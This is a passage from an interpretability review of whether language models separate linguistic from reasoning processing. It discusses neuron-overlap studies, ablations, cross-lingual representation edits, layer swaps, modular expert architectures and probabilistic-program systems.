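| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
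| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap within domains is 1.4 times the overlap across them, about the same as the ratio in the circuits (0.15 to 0.11). Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so chance doesn't explain most of the 10.2%. A task's most important neurons seem fairly specialised, while many of the less important ones seem to serve other domains too.

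A circuit has to include enough of these less important parts to do the task, which could make circuits look less separate. Han and colleagues did not test whether their 0.1% of neurons would be enough to do a task, and they probably would not be. Hanna and colleagues needed about a quarter of the model when they built circuits from whole heads and blocks. Circuits built from single output units were closer to that size than to the size of circuits built from edges, which needed only a few per cent.

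The measured overlap also depends on the size of the parts being compared. An edge connects whole heads or blocks, and a block contains thousands of neurons. If grammar and arithmetic used different neurons in the same two blocks, their circuits could share the edge between those blocks without sharing any neurons. Han and colleagues scored only feed-forward neurons, though, so their results don't show whether language and reasoning share attention heads.

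Models seem to represent more properties than they have neurons, which is called *superposition*. One neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated things, so two circuits could overlap without sharing a function. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge this but do not correct for it. They argue that the brain may have the same problem, yet its language network still does not consistently overlap with other networks.

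The models also differed in size and training. The six models that Han and colleagues tested show no sign that modularity increases with size. Overlap within domains was 5.9 times the overlap across domains in OLMo 2 32B, but 4.3 times in the larger Mistral Large, which has 123 billion weights. Instruction training seems an unlikely explanation, since earlier research that both studies cite found that further training mostly preserves a model's circuits.

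The choice of tasks probably made the domains in the larger study look more unified than they are. Five of its eight language tasks test agreement, and three of those are versions of determiner-noun agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had already found that different types of agreement share more units than other grammatical rules do. The arithmetic tasks also include the same types of sum in both digits and words. Such near-duplicates raise the average overlap within a domain, but they cannot explain all of it. Han and colleagues report that even quite different tasks in one domain, such as mathematics and computer code, share more neurons than tasks in different domains.

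Hanna and colleagues also put object tracking, number comparison and fact recall into a single functional class. If these depend on different mechanisms, functional tasks should overlap little with each other, which is what the study found. Dividing reasoning into several domains is therefore an improvement, and closer to the organisation of the brain. But it explains only the low overlap among functional tasks, not why grammar tasks overlapped with them almost as much as with each other.

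*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* used another method and reached an intermediate conclusion. It linked skills to modules in a network and found clusters of modules with distinct patterns of skills, but not the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems. A model can have both specialised neurons and widely distributed skills if each skill depends on a few specialised neurons and many shared ones.

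### Does the division depend on reasoning?

Han and colleagues argue that language and reasoning tasks have different top neurons, and that these neurons are grouped according to the computations a model performs, in a way that mirrors the human brain. They suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. The grouping could instead reflect some other difference between the tasks, such as their wording.

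To test this, they ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. It answered both versions of a pair correctly 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning. Guessing would give 25%; GPT-2 did worse on the reasoning tasks because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. If the grouping came from the wording of the tasks, it should have appeared in GPT-2 as well.

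GPT-2 separated language from the other domains but showed little sign of separating types of reasoning. Its neurons overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, compared with at least 3.5 times in each of the large models. Almost all of this effect came from language. When the researchers left out the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant (p = 0.05), whereas leaving out any other domain made little difference.

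Han and colleagues take this to show that the grouping depends on ability, because the only domain that stood out was the one in which GPT-2 performed well. That is a reasonable interpretation of the finer division among formal, physical and social reasoning. But GPT-2 could not do the reasoning tasks, so the split between language and the rest can't have been a split between language and reasoning. It may only have separated tasks the model could do from tasks it couldn't, or grammatical choices from questions about content. The same split in a large model could have the same cause, at least partly. The GPT-2 comparison is therefore better evidence that the three kinds of reasoning are separate from one another than that language is separate from all three.

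The comparison has limits even for the finer division. GPT-2 differs from the other models in size, age and training as well as ability. It also has only 36,864 neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons per task. Overlaps between such small sets are noisy.

### What minimal pairs leave out

Minimal pairs make a separation easier to find. A neuron's score is zero if its value is the same for both versions, however much the answer depends on it. Neurons that recognise an addition problem respond in much the same way to "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so they score low, while neurons that distinguish 15 from 16 score higher. In the language tasks, the versions usually differ in grammatical number or gender, so the high-scoring neurons are those that distinguish singular from plural or "himself" from "herself". The arithmetic and language sets could be entirely separate even if the model used the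 same neurons to read every problem.

Researchers test a circuit by replacing the values outside it with values from an alternative input, but the parts outside the circuit still process whatever the two inputs have in common. A circuit for comparing years may therefore depend on a lot of parsing that isn't counted as part of it.

Ablation with swapped values has the same blind spot, but setting neurons to zero or to their average does not. Han and colleagues compared all three methods in Qwen2.5 32B.

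| Neurons ablated | Method | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | swapped | 19.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Language | mean | 6.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Language | zero | 8.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Formal reasoning | swapped | 32.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Formal reasoning | mean | 8.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Formal reasoning | zero | 6.2 points | 0.7 points |

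Replacing the neurons' values with means or zeros causes much smaller losses within domains than swapping them does. Swapped values push the model towards the wrong answer, while means and zeros only remove information. But reasoning still survived the loss of the language neurons, and language survived the loss of the reasoning neurons, so the dissociation doesn't depend on swapping values.

These ablations cannot show that a model reasons without the components it uses to read, because selection with minimal pairs had already excluded most of those components. The ablations also left most of the model's grammar intact. A model that sometimes confuses "that" with "those" can still process a question about a sum. The units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found with their localizer should include some used for reading in general, and zeroing them made some models produce gibberish (though outlier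 units may explain part of the damage). The neurons that Han and colleagues call language neurons may be only the part of the language system that chooses the correct form of a word.

One example suggests that the separation extends beyond single words. The researchers zeroed the top 5% of language neurons in Qwen2.5 32B and asked it to compare a rubber band left in a hot car for several days with one kept at room temperature. The model made errors in grammar and word formation but correctly explained that the heated band would pull back less strongly. After they instead zeroed the top 5% of neurons for physical reasoning, the model wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. This resembles the double dissociation in brain-damaged patients more closely than any of the accuracy scores do, although it comes from only one question put to one model.

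### Wording, answers and brain networks

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues tested whether this could explain their groups by regrouping the tasks by prompt similarity. They measured similarity in four ways, from simple counts of shared words to a separate model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. Of the four measures, the sentence model matched the four domains most closely, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the neurons. The language model's own input embeddings did no better than chance, at 0.04.

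Two tasks overlapped more when they belonged to the same domain, even after allowing for the similarity of their prompts. The estimated effect was significant with all four measures of similarity, but it was 0.14 standard deviations with the sentence model and 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. The meaning of the prompts therefore accounts for a sizeable part of the grouping but apparently not all of it.

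These controls compare only the questions, not the answers. Attribution patching is used to find neurons that raise the score of one answer over another, so tasks with similar answers could share neurons that only promote those words. For instance, all nine arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers. Some spell the numbers out and others use digits, and shared answer words would not easily explain overlap between these formats. But most of the language tasks call for one of two grammatical forms, and few of the reasoning tasks do. Answer type could therefore account for some of the separation between language and reasoning, and comparing prompts would not reveal this.

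Prompt formats may also have added to the overlap between some domains. Seven of the nine physical tasks begin with two solved examples, as do three of the social tasks. This might be one reason physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains (4.7%), though the study did not test it.

The claim that the model's organisation mirrors the brain's also depends on how the researchers sorted the tasks. They acknowledge that no one has directly tested many of the tasks in a brain scanner, and that they assigned these to networks based on what each network generally does. At least one assignment looks doubtful. They placed syllogisms, along with arithmetic and computer code, in the multiple demand network, but Kean and colleagues found that harder syllogisms activated areas outside that network. If models use many of the same neurons for deduction and arithmetic, they may divide reasoning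 less finely than people do.

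## Experiments that vary the language and keep the problem

Grammar tasks and reasoning tasks differ in their wording and answers as well as in the abilities they need, so it is hard to tell why a model uses different neurons for them. Translating a school mathematics problem from English into Swahili or Japanese avoids this difficulty, because almost every word changes but the solution stays the same. Researchers can give a model the same problem in several languages, find which part of its internal state changes, and remove or swap that part to see whether the model can still solve the problem.

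In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) weakened the signal of a particular language in ten models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. They expected that if models keep reasoning apart from language, as the brain does, this would leave reasoning intact and might even improve it. They tested eleven languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili.

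### Removing what differs between languages

To find that signal, Zhao and colleagues ran 7,500 mathematics problems through each model in every language. At each layer, they averaged the states at the last token separately for each language. Averaging cancels most of what is particular to any one problem, so the averages differ mainly because of the language. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the averages vary most. With eleven languages, there are at most ten such directions.

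If the columns of $M$ are these directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, the edit to a state $h$ is

$$h' = h - \lambda M M^\top h,$$

where $M M^\top h$ is the part of the state that lies along the language directions and $\lambda$ is the share of it to remove.

Suppose a state has only two units, and there are two problems and two languages.

| | English | French | French, all removed | French, 40% removed |
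|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | (12, −9) | (15, −5) | (12, −9) | (13.8, −6.6) |
| Problem B | (4, −3) | (7, 1) | (4, −3) | (5.8, −0.6) |
| Average | (8, −6) | (11, −2) | (8, −6) | (9.8, −3.6) |

The French and English averages differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so the language direction is (0.6, 0.8). For problem A in French, the component along this direction is 0.6 × 15 + 0.8 × (−5) = 5. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) gives (12, −9), the state for the same problem in English. The difference between problems A and B is perpendicular to the language direction, so removing the component doesn't change it. Removing only 40% of the component moves the French states part of the way towards the English ones.

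In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed up to 40% of the language signal in the middle layers and added up to 40% in the higher layers to keep the model answering in the right language. They edited only the states for the prompt, not those for the text the model generated.

Average accuracy rose in all ten models on all three benchmarks. The gains were 0.5 to 3.5 points on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, 1.0 to 5.9 points on a test of common sense, and 0.5 to 4.0 points on a test of general knowledge. In Qwen2.5 3B, the edit raised the MGSM score from 55.8% to 59.0%, nearly as much as reinforcement learning on translated problems did (60.3%).

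The choice of layer affected the output language more than accuracy. Removing the signal in the lower or middle layers improved accuracy and had little effect on the language of the answer. Removing it in the upper layers made the models much less likely to reason and answer in the language of the question. The "damage" in this experiment is therefore mostly a switch of language, often to English, and is weak evidence of whether the models could still write grammatically.

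The gains are small, and Zhao and colleagues report the best results from a search over edit strengths. With 250 problems per language, each problem is worth 0.4 percentage points, so a lucky setting could account for some of the improvement. English scores also rose in several models. On the common-sense test, Qwen2.5 7B went from 73% to 78% in English, although the edit barely changed its English states. Zhao and colleagues take such gains as a sign that language-specific signals interfere with reasoning even in English, but choosing the best of several settings would also raise scores.

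Most of the gap between languages also remained after the edit. Qwen2.5 7B then solved 93% of the MGSM problems in English but only 20% in Swahili, up from 17% before the edit. Either the model reasons differently in Swahili, or it often fails to understand the problem.

### What the edit leaves behind

In the two-unit example, translation adds the same vector to every state. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well this describes four real models. They took the difference between the states for the same problem in two languages and measured how much of its squared length lay along the language directions. On MGSM, this share was lowest in the middle layers, where ten directions accounted for only 24% to 45% of the squared length.

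They then removed all the signal along those directions and trained a new probe, which identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy. The accuracy of a probe trained before the removal dropped to between 24% and 36% in three of the models. The edit had therefore disrupted the pattern the old probe relied on, but the state still encoded the language in other directions. Because the edit weakens only part of the language signal, it cannot show how a model would reason with no information about the language.

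Punglia and colleagues also checked whether the extra correct answers were in the language of the question. They tried 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5 7B and counted the answers that were both correct and in that language.

| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Version with the most correct answers | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Version with the most answers that were both | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

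Twelve versions improved accuracy, but only three improved the combined score. The version that gained the most correct answers also moved many responses into another language, so it may have helped by getting the model to work in English or Chinese.

Changing the prompt had a similar effect without editing the states. Punglia and colleagues kept each problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the answer cue in English. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in Qwen2.5 7B and 6.5 points in GLM-Z1 9B, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 65 and 77 points. When they also told GLM-Z1 to answer in the language of the problem, its accuracy was still about 4 points higher, and 97% of its answers were in the right language.

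This doesn't overturn the original gains, as Punglia and colleagues acknowledge, because the two studies used different procedures. Zhao and colleagues tuned the strengths for each language, and most of their models stayed in the question's language at least as often after the edit as before. But it weakens the explanation that language is noise that obstructs reasoning. Moving the model into a context where it reasons better, usually an English one, could produce much the same result.

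### Shared layers in the middle

Other experiments swap parts between languages instead of removing them. In a 2025 study, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. Together they activated features for largeness, and features that tracked the prompt's language helped turn that concept into "large", "grand" or "大".

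The researchers then replaced one set of features at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These swaps are better evidence than overlap alone, because they show that the model uses the shared features. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as normal before they changed the answer, so the traced circuit is probably incomplete.

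Across translated paragraphs on many topics, the features shared between languages were concentrated in the model's middle layers, while features in the beginning and end layers were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did.

Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, found a similar arrangement in longer reasoning. They trained six copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each to reason in a different language, using translations of the same English material. Training changed the weights of the middle layers in similar ways across all six copies, but changed the outer layers differently depending on the language.

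They then copied ten middle layers from the English model into the French one. The French model still wrote its reasoning in French, but its average score on five benchmarks rose from 72.4% to 74.7%. Extending the swap into later layers made it stop reasoning in French. The table compares the swapped models with models that reason in English but answer in the language of the question.

| Language | Reasons in own language | Same, with English middle layers | Reasons in English |
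|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4% | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| German | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% |
| Spanish | 72.4% | 74.8% | 74.3% |
| Chinese | 70.8% | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 69.1% | 70.5% |

Moving the middle layers into a French model improved its French reasoning, whereas layers that worked only in English should have disrupted it. The six models share a common ancestor, which makes their layers easier to exchange, but this alone wouldn't explain why swapping the middle layers preserved the language and swapping the later ones did not.

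The experiment also suggests that much of the difficulty with Swahili comes from understanding the question. The Swahili model scored 67.0% on questions in Swahili and 72.4% on the same questions in English, although it reasoned in Swahili both times. For French, the difference was only 1.4 points.

### Word order comes before the words

Translation experiments divide the language-specific stages more finely. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, copied internal states from one translation prompt to another and found that the state encodes the output language at an earlier layer than the concept to be translated. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling meaning from language in LLM-based machine translation*, studied whole sentences. Across three model families and 20 translation directions, they found distinct sets of attention heads for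 controlling the target language and for preserving meaning.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) separates word order from the choice of language. In one example, a model is translating "I saw the green car" into French and has reached "J'ai vu la". French puts the noun first, so the next word is "voiture". In a second run, the model is translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, which puts the adjective first, so the next word is "rode". When the researchers copied the state at one layer from the Dutch run into the French run, the prediction in Llama 3 8B changed in steps.

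| Layer copied | Next word | Word order | Language | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | voiture ("car") | French | French | green car |
| From layer 14 | verte ("green") | Dutch | French | green car |
| From layer 17 | groene ("green") | Dutch | Dutch | green car |
| From layer 19 | rode ("red") | Dutch | Dutch | red chair |

At layer 14, the model therefore switched to the Dutch word order while still choosing a French word. The study tested three models on three kinds of word order. In eight of the nine combinations, order switched first, then language, then content at successively later layers. In the ninth, order and language switched at the same layer.

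The steps are clearer in this example than in the averages. Copying a layer never raised the average probability of a word that fit the new word order but was still in the old language by more than 0.10, and in mGPT, the smallest model, the increase was close to zero. The sequence shows only when each kind of information reaches the position where the model predicts the next word. Meaning arrives there last, but the model could have computed the meaning of "red chair" much earlier, at the English words themselves, and moved it only when it was needed.

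In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single attention head had a large influence on word order. Replacing the head's output with its average from a language with a different word order shifted the predicted order but barely increased the probability of words from that language. The effect on word order was small, as one might expect from changing one head, and neither model showed it when the target language was German.

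### The pull of English

When Lasbordes and colleagues gave the French model middle layers from the German or Chinese model instead of the English one, it did not improve. If the middle layers were neutral between languages, their source language should not have mattered. They suggest that reasoning develops better in English because the original model's middle layers already lean towards it. Another possible explanation is that the English model learned from cleaner data, since the reasoning examples were originally in English and were machine-translated into the other languages.

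Other evidence does point to a lean towards English. After Zhao and colleagues removed the language signal, the states for other languages moved towards those for English. This happened even to the Chinese states in Qwen, whose training data included a great deal of Chinese. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) reviews further studies in which internal representations are English-centred and reasoning drifts into English when nothing prevents it.

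The translation study gives an example of what this tendency toward English can look like. The researchers converted the states of intermediate layers into word probabilities, as if each were the last layer. When Llama 3 translated "den roten Apfel" from German into French, the intermediate layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red". This order follows French grammar, which puts the noun first in this phrase, so the model was evidently not composing an English sentence and then translating it.

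This English stage did not appear in mGPT, a model trained on a balanced mix of languages. The lean toward English may therefore come from the training data rather than from any requirement of reasoning, although mGPT is also smaller and weaker. Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for meaning work across languages but have stronger direct connections to English words, so English acts as the default output.

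### Damaging one language or all of them

If languages share a core and have separate parts around it, ablating one language's separate part should harm only that language. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the audit of 17 models, partly supports this. Only five models showed a full double dissociation between Chinese and English, because the effect of ablating the English units was usually unreliable. But every model showed some separation when the researchers combined the effects of the two ablations.

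The asymmetry depended on how the researchers chose the neurons. When they selected those that were most active for a language, instead of those with the largest estimated effect on predictions, the English effect became significant in seven of nine models and the Chinese effect was not significant in two. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence that models use "English" neurons for every language, in which case removing them should hurt Chinese as well. The researchers also tested the damage on only 12 sentences per language. The audit supports the existence of some language-specific parts, but it doesn't show which language has the more separate ones.

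In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six models further on English, Chinese and French, identified the weights important for all three languages, and set the top 1% to zero. Probes for sentence structure then did worse in every language. The models' states also became much less useful for predicting the brain activity of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language, and the average correlation fell by 60%. Removing weights important for a single language did less damage and mostly affected predictions for native speakers of that language.

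Damaging the core raised Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity on English text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million. Its vocabulary has only about 150,000 tokens, so the damaged model did much worse than random guessing. Cui and colleagues compared this with the effect of removing random weights, but they concede that general corruption could still explain part of the result. They did not test reasoning, so the core could serve language alone or include weights that the model needs for everything it does.

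### Independence from a language and independence from language

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can separate reasoning from language. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that much of a model's reasoning is *language-neutral*, meaning that it works in much the same way whether the problem is in French or Thai. Such reasoning could still be linguistic, because it could depend on the grammar and word meanings that all these languages express. *Non-linguistic* reasoning would be language-neutral and would also work without them.

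A middle layer shared across languages could still contain a great deal of linguistic knowledge. The word-order heads work across several languages, but they control grammar. The antonym circuit is another example, because knowing that "large" is the opposite of "small" depends on word meaning, which counts as formal competence. The probe that Wang and colleagues trained to recognise ungrammatical English also worked to some extent in Swedish and Chinese.

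The method for removing language signals cannot make this distinction, because it finds only differences between the languages' averages. In the two-unit example, problems A and B could instead be a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. The edit would preserve the difference between them, because that difference is the same in English and French.

The comparison with the brain has the same gap. Cui and colleagues cite evidence that the human language network responds to many languages, so it too is at least partly language-neutral. Weakening the difference between French and English in a model is closer to making a bilingual person less aware of which language they are reading than to silencing that network.

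Language-neutral reasoning is still relevant to the larger question, because if a model had learned arithmetic separately in each language, its arithmetic could hardly be independent of language as such. The layer swaps and the shared features make such separate learning unlikely, at least for languages that are well represented in training. To test whether reasoning is independent of language as such, researchers would have to disable the grammar and word meanings that languages share and see whether the model could still reason. Han and colleagues came closer to this when they ablated neurons for grammar within a single language, but most of the model's grammar remained intact.

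## Models built to keep language and reasoning apart

Researchers can also build a separation into a model instead of searching for one that arose in training. If a model with separate parts for language and reasoning works well, the separation is possible, and researchers can measure its drawbacks and test whether it makes the model easier to understand. But such a model would be weak evidence about ordinary models, which may be organised quite differently.

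One design divides each layer of a language model into labelled modules. Another uses the language model as a translator and leaves the inference to a separate program.

### Four experts in every layer

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) took small pretrained models and gave each layer four parallel modules, or *experts*, modelled on brain networks. The language expert is based on the language network, the logic expert on the multiple demand network, the social expert on the theory of mind network, and the world expert on the default mode network, which is active when people recall the past or imagine the future. Each expert is a full copy of the layer, with its own attention heads and feed-forward block. A small component called a *router* scores the four experts and sends each token to the one with the highest score, so a token can pass through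 the language expert in one layer and the logic expert in the next.

Training had three stages:

1. The researchers collected 3,055 problems with worked answers, about a third each for logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. GPT-4o assigned every phrase in the answers to one of the four experts, and training adjusted each expert on its own phrases. The language expert had no problems of its own, only the phrases that GPT-4o gave it.
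2. They froze the experts and trained the router to choose between them, using the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on a large set of general instructions without labels. Nothing in this stage forced the experts to keep their roles, but in the 1-billion-weight Llama model the routing hardly changed.

In the trained models, arithmetic went mainly to the logic expert and questions about people's feelings to the social expert. The early layers relied on the language expert whatever the topic. The labels didn't specify which layers should use which expert, so this order emerged in training. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare it to the brain, where the language network processes a sentence before other networks reason about it. However, a token's state contains little context in the early layers, so the router may have had little basis for choosing any other expert.

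### Removing an expert

Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several. Removing the language expert greatly reduced scores on most tasks.

So reasoning did not survive the loss of language in the model, although it did in the two men with severe aphasia. This may be only because the model could no longer process the questions. The benchmarks also included no dedicated test of grammar, so they don't show that language survives the loss of the logic expert. The results are therefore not evidence of a double dissociation between language and reasoning, even though the model was designed to separate them.

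Users can steer the model by switching experts off. In a public demo, the *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*, they tick a box to disable an expert, and the remaining experts process the tokens it would have handled. AlKhamissi and colleagues give examples in which they kept only the language expert and one other. Without the social expert, the model's reply was coherent and analytical but lacked empathy. This gives users more direct control than most ordinary models offer, although the evidence is only a few examples.

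### The cost in accuracy

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their models with two baselines trained on the same amount of data. One was an ordinary model with a single block per layer. The other had four experts per layer but no labels to make them specialise.

| Model | Design | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (Minerva) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
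| Llama 3.2 1B | ordinary | 36.8% | 4.8% | 29.7% | 30.4% |
| | unlabelled experts | 30.5% | 3.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% |
| | labelled experts | 34.7% | 4.6% | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ordinary | 58.0% | 14.4% | 48.6% | 44.1% |
| | unlabelled experts | 51.6% | 12.3% | 45.2% | 42.2% |
| | labelled experts | 57.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 42.0% |

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that their design matches or outperforms comparable baselines. That is fair for the comparison with unlabelled experts, but the ordinary model beat the labelled one on seven of eight benchmarks at both sizes. Several of these gaps are within the margin of error, though the 3-point gap in general knowledge at the larger size is not. After further training on human preferences, the labelled 1B model overtook the ordinary one, averaging 26.8% compared with 25.4%.

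The loss in accuracy therefore seems small and may depend on the training. The design also needs more memory, because four copies of every block have about four times as many weights, even though each token uses only one copy per layer.

### Whether the labels stay accurate

The labels are useful only if they describe what the experts do on new inputs. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the routing on questions that GPT-5 wrote for each expert. But GPT-5 used the same expert descriptions that GPT-4o had used to label the training data, so the questions were probably close to what the router had learned.

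A better test used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for an unrelated study. Sentences with higher ratings for mental states were more likely to go to the social expert, and those about physical objects and places to the world expert. Grammaticality ratings correlated only somewhat with use of the language expert, mainly in the early layers. None of the ratings could test the logic expert.

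Many of the school mathematics problems are stories about people, yet solving them depended on the logic expert and not on the social one. This suggests that the router responds to more than the topic. However, the first stage of training included 100 problems from the same collection. A stricter test would use misleading wording, such as a logic puzzle disguised as a request for advice about a friend. Deceptive wording made a probe on an ordinary model much less accurate, and a router could have the same weakness.

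Even when the router chooses the expected expert, the label describes what that expert was trained on, which may not be all it does. Each expert began as a copy of a layer that already contributed to every task, so the language expert could still do some arithmetic. Likewise, the model may be reasoning about other people even when few tokens go to the social expert.

The built-in experts can also be used to check localizers. The localizers for language and for demanding tasks identified the matching experts, but the one for theory of mind was unreliable. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that its ten pairs of stories were too few. If so, this flaw in the method may partly explain the failure to find social units in ordinary models.

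### From a sentence to a program

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) separates language from inference more completely. A language model, Codex, translates sentences into a *probabilistic program*, code that describes a situation with some random elements. A separate engine then runs the program to work out what is likely.

In one example, the researchers wrote a short program that models a tug-of-war tournament. Each player has a fixed strength, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Players also differ in how often they are lazy. A lazy player pulls with half their strength, and the side that pulls harder wins.

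Suppose a user writes "Josh won against Lio" and asks whether Josh would beat Gabe. Given the program and a few sample translations, Codex can turn the statement and the question into two lines of code:

```
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(lio)))
(query (won-against '(josh) '(gabe)))
```

The engine draws random strengths for the players, discards every draw in which Josh fails to beat Lio, and counts how often Josh beats Gabe in the rest. If nobody were ever lazy, we could calculate the answer by hand. There are six equally likely ways to rank three players, and Josh is above Lio in three of them: Josh–Lio–Gabe, Josh–Gabe–Lio and Gabe–Josh–Lio. Josh is also above Gabe in two of those three, so he beats Gabe with probability 2/3. Laziness makes the first win less informative and brings the answer closer to 1/2. In the researchers' longer version, Josh also beats Alex, and then Lio and Alex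 together, and the engine calculates only a 23.9% chance that Gabe beats Josh.

A reader can check every assumption behind this answer. The code also determines the answer, apart from sampling error, whereas an expert's label only roughly indicates the kind of processing that took place.

But the code does not show why Codex chose a particular translation. Codex translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, "real slackers" as laziness above 0.9, and "several of the faculty" as at least three people. A reader can disagree with these numbers but can't see where they came from. Wong and colleagues call the translator a "black-box statistical model". They also ask where translation ends and inference begins, since deciding what a speaker means by "several" already takes some reasoning.

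### When the language model writes the whole program

The boundary is even less clear when the language model also decides what the program should contain. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B read descriptions of sports matches, suggested which causes mattered, and wrote the program. When told that a player had just had an energy drink, it wrote code that multiplied the player's pulling strength by 1.3. The engine then combined this adjustment with the match results.

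The system's estimates were closer to people's judgments than Llama's own estimates were, whether or not Llama wrote out its reasoning. The advantage was largest when the descriptions included unexpected details like the energy drink. Matching people's judgments doesn't show that the estimates were correct, however. The language model also does some of the causal reasoning, such as working out that a drink adds 30% to someone's strength, so the design gains generality by giving up some of the separation between language and reasoning.

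Reading the programs uncovered mistakes. In one case, Llama wrote that a canoe race depends on a team's average speed, but the code did not always use the average. Many programs also failed to carry a shoulder injury over to later matches until the researchers supplied a library for reasoning about time. Either error would be hard to detect from the final estimate alone.

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that this division of labour is closer to human thought and could work with much smaller language models, because they would only need to understand language. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary and acknowledges that people wrote at least part of the code in the domains with the best predictions. The essay also points to the uneven abilities of ordinary models. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a difficult high-school contest but under 75% on one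 for third and fourth graders. Such failures are a good reason to want reasoning that people can check, but they don't show that good reasoning requires a separate engine.

### What ordinary experts specialise in

Many large language models already contain experts and routers. Mixture-of-experts designs have become the dominant choice for scaling up language models, according to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026). Developers adopted them mainly for efficiency, because a model can have many weights but use only a fraction of them for each token.

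Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), rather than in broad fields like biology. They also tested 58 concepts in 12 models and found that single neurons identified a concept more accurately in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary ones. This comparison probably favours the experts. For each concept, the researchers picked the best expert in the best layer, which gave them many more candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had already sent to it.

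*RouterInterp* (2026) reaches a less encouraging conclusion about labelling experts. For each expert, it took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, and found that they were spread over many unrelated topics. The two results may be compatible, because Herbst and colleagues based their labels on the text where an expert had a large effect. A router can send an expert many kinds of token even if the expert has a large effect on only a few of them.

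Neither study directly compares language with reasoning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They found that a small "standing committee" of experts did most of the processing in every academic subject they tested. These experts seemed to handle both syntax and the structure of reasoning, while others supplied knowledge of particular subjects. If so, the main division in these models is between general processing, which includes both language and reasoning, and specialised knowledge. But the analysis of the experts' roles was qualitative, and testing different subjects is not a good way to separate grammar from reasoning.

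Whole experts may also be too large a unit of analysis. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found neurons specific to one domain inside experts that served several. Differences in vocabulary explained part of this specialization. In OLMoE, the overlap between neurons selected for different domains rose from 24% to 48% when the researchers counted only tokens that appeared in all the domains, but the neurons selected for the same tokens still differed between domains. Language and reasoning could therefore use different neurons in the same expert, as they seem to in ordinary models.

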